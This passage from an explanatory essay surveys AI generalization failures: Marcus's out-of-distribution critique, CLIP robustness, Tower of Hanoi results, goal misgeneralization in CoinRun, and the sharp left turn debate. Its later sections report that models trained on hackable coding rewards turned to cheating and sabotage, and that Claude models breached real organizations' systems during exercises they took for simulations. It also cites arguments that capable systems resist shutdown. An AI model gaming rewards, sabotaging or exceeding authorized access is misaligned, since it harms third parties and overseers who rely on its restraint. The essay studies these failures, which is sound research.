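Marcus nevertheless extended the claim to language models. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argued that neural networks handle "outliers" badly, just as they did in the 1990s, and noted that people now often call this the problem of distribution shift. One example was a crash involving a driverless system and an overturned double trailer. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, explained that the system had not been trained on pictures of one. A person would have seen that something big was in the road, but Marcus argued that networks have no good way to learn a rule as general as "don't run into big things".

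Another example was long multiplication. A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, so the rest are in effect outliers, whereas a calculator's algorithm works for all of them. Marcus had already pointed out in *Math is hard* (2023) that a model with 2 billion parameters still made multiplication errors after training on 50 million arithmetic records.

This claim differs from the one in the 1998 paper. A long multiplication contains only familiar digits, and a picture of an overturned trailer only familiar pixel values. By the original definition, both are new combinations inside the training space, where Marcus had proved nothing. The later essay predicts failure when an input is "far enough from the space of trained examples", but doesn't explain how to measure that distance. The benchmark results make the prediction plausible as an empirical generalization,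 but the weight-update rule doesn't support it.

### Web-sized training data

One reply is that the boundary matters less in practice as the training data grow. Data drawn from much of the web already include fog, sketches and toy animals, so few inputs will be new to a model trained on them.

To test this, researchers need to separate robustness from general accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared about 200 ImageNet classifiers and found that they could largely predict a classifier's accuracy on a shifted test set from its ordinary accuracy. They defined effective robustness as the amount by which a model's accuracy on the shifted set exceeds that prediction. For example, if classifiers that score 76% on ImageNet usually score 33% on a shifted set, and those that score 80% usually score 37%, then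 a new classifier that scores 80% and 37% has no effective robustness, even though it does better on both sets than a typical 76% classifier. A classifier that scores 76% and 45% has an effective robustness of 12 percentage points. Most of the classifiers they tested had little or none.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with accompanying text. On ImageNet, their best version matched the 76.2% accuracy of ResNet-101, a standard classifier. It scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, compared with 32.6% for ResNet-101. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, it scored 88.9%, compared with 37.7%. When they fitted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by 9.2 percentage points, but its average accuracy on the shifted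 datasets fell slightly.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons why CLIP was more robust than earlier classifiers: the size of the training set, its variety, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and CLIP's loss function. They found that the variety of the data explained most of the gain and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. For example, when they trained a model by CLIP's method on ImageNet photographs with their original captions, it was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

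This finding shows that training data can make models more robust, but it also suggests that CLIP did well on drawings because it had trained on drawings, which is what Marcus would expect. *LAION-C* (2025) tested whether models could also handle unfamiliar distortions. It argued that the blur and JPEG damage in ImageNet-C no longer count as novel, because both are common in web images, and introduced six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Many current models struggled with these, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, which familiarity with the particular distortions can't easily explain.

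Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark, *OODBench*, has about 40,000 yes-or-no items about common objects that are either incidental to the scene or unusual in form. All ten models tested were less accurate on these items than on ordinary images. But Lin and colleagues used other image-and-text models to select the items, choosing objects that those models matched poorly to their names. If models trained on similar web data share weaknesses, this selection almost guarantees a drop in accuracy. The result shows that models trained on web-scale data can still make errors on common objects, but it is weaker evidence that novelty is the reason.

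### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025 the dispute moved to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple, tested such models on puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, though they had room for more.

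One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus noted that Claude got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost nothing right with eight, and took this as further support for the 1998 argument. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's lead authors, told Marcus that giving the models the solution algorithm hadn't helped. Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, but argued that an artificial general intelligence should have a computer's reliability as well as human adaptability.

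A constant error rate per move could cause some of this decline, even without any boundary in the training data. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255, about twice as many. If a model solves the seven-disc puzzle 80% of the time and is equally reliable at each move of the eight-disc one, it should solve the eight-disc puzzle about 0.8² = 64% of the time. The actual result was near zero, so something else must also have gone wrong, perhaps because the models stopped before writing out so many moves.

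Alex Lawsen replied in a 2025 comment, written with the help of Claude, that some versions of the tests' river-crossing puzzle had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, rather than for the list of 32,767 moves, they wrote correct programs. Two readers of Marcus's article also reported that chatbots had solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight or nine discs.

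The river-crossing puzzle is better evidence for Marcus's claim than the Tower of Hanoi. In the Apple tests, a version of Claude could reliably produce the 31 moves for a five-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable river crossing that needed only 11. Farajtabar and colleagues suggested that river crossings of that size are rare on the web. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with solutions all over the web, so it is a poor example of a problem outside the training distribution.

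Newer models have overcome many failures of this sort. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. 44% of the findings had expired, and another 34% had weakened. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. One expired finding was that models failed at arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, a natural test of whether a model has learned a procedure or only its most common examples.

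The reversal curse, in which a model learns that A is B but can't then answer that B is A, had weakened but not disappeared. In 1998 Marcus described much the same failure in a network that learned family relationships. It could learn that Cain's sibling is Abel but not infer that Abel's sibling is Cain.

### Machine-made proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred new mathematical results from an unreleased model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026). Such a construction would be hard to describe as a near copy of anything in the training data.

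In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) replied that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence or only a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. OpenAI had not disclosed the method or the failure rate, so Marcus thought outsiders couldn't tell which.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof, made with Claude, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organizations behind Lean and its library endorsed it the next day. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate.

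Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but argued that it showed little about AI in general. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and the proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have no equivalent. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov by Deep Blue, a chess computer that had few uses outside chess. The article does not mention the training distribution.

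The point about guidance is fair for this proof, though *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial idea late in the argument. The point doesn't apply well to the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s reporting that most of them came from a single prompt.

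The point about Lean is stronger. A checker can't invent a proof, but it can reject failed attempts, so a system that succeeds once in a thousand tries can still produce a correct proof. The proofs therefore show that neural networks can produce correct work well beyond existing mathematics, which counts against any claim that they must fail there, but not how often the networks succeed. That rate matters for a driverless car, which gets only one attempt when it meets an overturned trailer. Developers can also train a model on its own Lean-verified proofs, which extends the training distribution into new mathematics.

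Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. In remarks quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI itself. Marcus and Yudkowsky both consider testing essential, but they disagree about how much of the world can be tested the way mathematics can.

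### Deciding what lies outside the distribution

Critics of Marcus's later claim can object that people often decide what is "outside the distribution" only after a model fails. An eight-disc puzzle then counts as too far from the training data if a model can't solve it, and as close enough if the model's successor can, so no result could refute the claim. Lin and colleagues describe recent work on failure detection that adopts this approach, labeling the examples a model misclassifies as out-of-distribution and the rest as in-distribution. Such labels may be useful for deciding when a system should abstain, but they can't explain why it failed.

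The objection doesn't affect the 1998 result, because the definition of the training space excluded odd numbers before the network saw any. By the same definition, the eight-disc puzzle is inside the training space because it contains no unfamiliar symbol, as is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So neither the failed puzzles nor the proofs tested the original result.

The reply that appeals to scale can also become untestable if someone explains every success by saying that the web data must have contained something similar, particularly when the developer keeps the training data secret.

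A fair test has to measure how familiar the examples are likely to be to the model before measuring its accuracy on them. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this by asking GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every sentence, but some sentences are much more probable in English than others, and the researchers could estimate that probability in advance. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was a probable sentence.

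## When abilities carry over to new situations and intended goals do not

GPT-4's trouble with improbable sentences was a failure of skill, but a system can also keep its skill in a new situation and use it for the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary program that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. In training, every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the program may get lost, go straight to a blue door, or go straight to the red objects. Reaching a door and reaching something red earned the same reward in training, so the training scores can't show which goal the program learned.

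### Two kinds of robustness

Hubinger and colleagues called the goal that a system appears to pursue, judging by its behavior, its behavioral objective. Even a bottle cap has one in the trivial sense of behaving like a bottle cap, so the concept is useful only for systems whose behavior steers toward some outcome. The researchers were mainly concerned with networks that search through possible plans and compare them by a criterion learned in training, but the maze program could fail in the same way without such a search.

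In a short note from the same project, *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed treating robustness as two quantities, roughly capabilities and alignment. More robustness in capabilities alone can make a system worse, a possibility that is missed if robustness is treated as a single quantity of which more is always better. A system that becomes totally confused in a new situation may do less harm than one that competently pursues the wrong objective. Mikulik conceded that neither quantity had an obvious measure. A commenter suggested measuring capabilities by inferring a reward function from the system's behavior in the new situation, then counting how many training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on it.

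Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, named and defined the two quantities. A system has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioral objective even outside the training distribution. It has objective robustness if perfectly pursuing that behavioral objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the training objective. The program that runs to red objects has capability robustness but not objective robustness. One commenter objected that "performs well" is unclear outside the training distribution. Another expected performance to rise smoothly with more data and computing power, without a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

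Researchers now call the red-object failure "goal misgeneralization", a term proposed by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Langosco, Koch and colleagues called it "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They changed the name partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing.

One can distinguish a badly specified reward from goal misgeneralization by checking how the system scores on the reward its designers wrote. Suppose they reward the program for reaching anything red because they assume that only doors are red. The program then earns full reward for running to a red chair, so the reward is at fault. If they instead reward it for reaching doors, it earns nothing for running to the chair, and the fault lies in the goal it learned. Goal misgeneralization is therefore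 one kind of failure under distribution shift, and the 2016 cleaning robot that keeps using factory chemicals in an office may be an early example.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compared two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Under one, the path comes from something that pursues a reward function R, and its probability is a weighted average over many possible reward functions:

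p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the weight given to each reward function in advance. Under the other explanation, a fixed rule with no objective produces the path. p_device(τ) is the same kind of average, taken over these rules. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agent(τ) is on average larger than p_device(τ).

In a test of the definition on a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent was pursuing an objective when it walked reliably to the place where its goal used to be. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

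Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after a change, since otherwise it only memorizes sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy, a reward that is correlated with the intended one in training but not after the change. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but they don't guarantee the failure. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends on which solutions its network and training method favor. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended objective or provides rewards more often.

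In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, though it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and increasing that percentage helped further.

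A little variety in training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In another maze, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favoring color over shape. The training data don't favor either choice, so this is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. As with underspecified image classifiers, the designers would have to supply the information missing from the training data.

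It can also be hard to say which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had learned different proxies for the coin.

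The paper acknowledges that its definition has limited practical use. Outside small grids, researchers would struggle to choose sensible weights for all possible objectives, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Some systems, such as groups of agents, also fit poorly into the division between agents and devices.

### A bad guide and a needless question

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system and added the requirement that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally counted a system as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would get it to pursue that goal. If the maze program goes to red objects because its vision system can't register blue, it meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call that a failure of capability.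 Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally or want to achieve it.

In one example, an existing DeepMind agent had to visit colored spheres in a simulated world, in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It often had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it past obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received the penalty for each mistake as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map, a failure of capability that lowered its score much less.

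In the other example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluated arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had been instructed to give the answer once all the values were known, but its behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question first. This example didn't involve reinforcement learning, and just ten conversations in a prompt served as the training data.

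Researchers designed most of the known examples of goal misgeneralization to produce it, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues said this about their own examples, and suggested measuring how often changing a feature that stayed fixed in training leads to goal misgeneralization.

### Training on the worst case

The 2% result in CoinRun depended on someone knowing that the coin's position mattered. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that finds such features itself. They first showed why ordinary training can miss them. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside its usual corner in one training maze in a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the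 best possible average can produce this agent. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes in deployment, and the agent can lose more than 0.5 in each by going to the corner, it can lose more than 0.45 on average.

Their remedy uses regret, the difference between an agent's score in a maze and the best score possible there. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. An ideal agent that can see the whole maze has no regret in any maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent that gets within 0.01 of that minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 on average under any mixture of mazes, including the one in deployment.

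This guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the situations that matter and the reward is correct in them. If the adversary can't paint a door blue, for example, the maze program won't learn from it to ignore color. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than ordinary training but didn't always find the ideal policy.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the problem will become much worse as AI systems become more capable. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that a system's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside its training distribution, but its alignment will not carry over. He called this moment a "sharp left turn".

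Soares's argument starts from the premise that some AI system will master fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the world, largely without being trained for its most impressive feats. Humans, similarly, reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares argued that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks, so training tends to pull it toward general competence. A further premise is that nothing pulls its objectives as strongly toward those of its designers, because competence is useful for almost any objective. A capable system can also achieve most objectives better if it keeps running, so competence works against any trained willingness to be shut down.

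Soares's main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and it produced appetites for food and sex that helped them do so. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they even invented condoms to prevent it.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that this history has causes that AI development lacks. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, but human culture allowed people to pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no comparable speedup available, because they already use most of their computing power to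 train the model itself.

Pope also denied that condom use shows what happens when a system is trained in one environment and used in another. He argued that people today learn from their own rewards throughout their lives, so they are new training runs rather than ancient humans deployed in modern conditions. He accepted that AI could improve quickly by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data, and he considered the second riskier for human values. But he expected existing alignment techniques to keep working on better models after ordinary engineering adjustments, and he urged researchers to test this.

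These points considerably weaken the analogy with evolution, but the premise that competence is useful for almost any objective doesn't depend on it. CoinRun is a small-scale example of skill generalizing when an objective doesn't, and it involves neither evolution nor a brain.

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, disputed the claim that nothing pulls a system toward human values. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers often build a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, by adding a small component to an existing model. This suggests that judging needs little extra training. People also write about values at great length, so a language model learns about them along with everything else. A system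 that is unsure whether something is good can treat it as bad, but uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to handle.

Soares could accept much of this. He expected models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, but denied that this was much evidence about what a more capable system would do. The dispute is therefore more about whether a system will act on its knowledge of what people value than about whether it will have that knowledge. Millidge didn't claim to know exactly how to instill values, and warned that a system trained hard against a reward model may exploit the reward model's errors. The CoinRun critic also shows that a learned judge can misgeneralize, although it had only game levels to learn from.

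*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, attributed part of the disagreement to how much autonomy each side imagines AI systems having. A supervisor can correct a system that misjudges a new situation, but an autonomous system must rely on what it has already learned. The review's conclusions were mostly pessimistic.

Soares acknowledged that skeptics of the argument may see no decisive evidence until it is too late. He said he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify those levels in advance.

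### Evidence from language models

It is often hard to tell whether a language model has misgeneralized a goal or learned from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggested that its training had included few harmful questions, so the goal of giving an informative answer would have fit the data as well as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If the raters preferred such advice, the model was doing what its training rewarded.

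In a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat because the reward was flawed, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotage. Safety training on chat prompts then produced good behavior in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer job. Its abilities carried over to those tasks without the restraint it had learned in chat.

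OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar limit for a different method. Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on general text and its later training as an assistant. When the midtraining documents were chosen to encourage aligned behavior, the model's behavior changed in tests that resembled those documents. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it scored about the same as a model trained on documents chosen to do the opposite. OpenAI described these as early negative results and remained hopeful about other versions of the method.

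Good behavior can spread too. In one experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial behavior only in health conversations also reduced deception and cheating in tests unrelated to health. So neither "capabilities generalize further" nor its opposite holds for every training method. The chat results favor Soares over Pope, who expects alignment techniques to mostly carry over, but in those results the task changed while the level of ability stayed the same. Soares predicts what will happen after a large jump in ability, which none of these experiments produced.

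### Simulated targets that were real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope.

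The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change meaningfully, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to identify the systems as real, so a simple inability to recognize reality can't explain the conduct.

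Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model attacked significantly less often. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

These incidents show a gap between testing and use, because the audits didn't predict what the models would do when the consequences were real. Goal misgeneralization is one possible explanation. If every target in training was simulated, "solve the exercise" and "solve the exercise without harming anyone" would have earned the same reward, as with the red objects and doors. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no single cause in training. The training may have rewarded recklessness,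 in which case the reward was faulty. Opus 4.7's response to the clues about authorization also suggests that it acted partly on a mistaken assumption about what the exercise allowed. To establish goal misgeneralization, researchers would have to show that training had correctly rewarded restraint and that the models had learned something else.

Anthropic has since added tests modeled on the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do to a real target. Anthropic said that building evaluations representative of a model's behavior in deployment is an open research problem.
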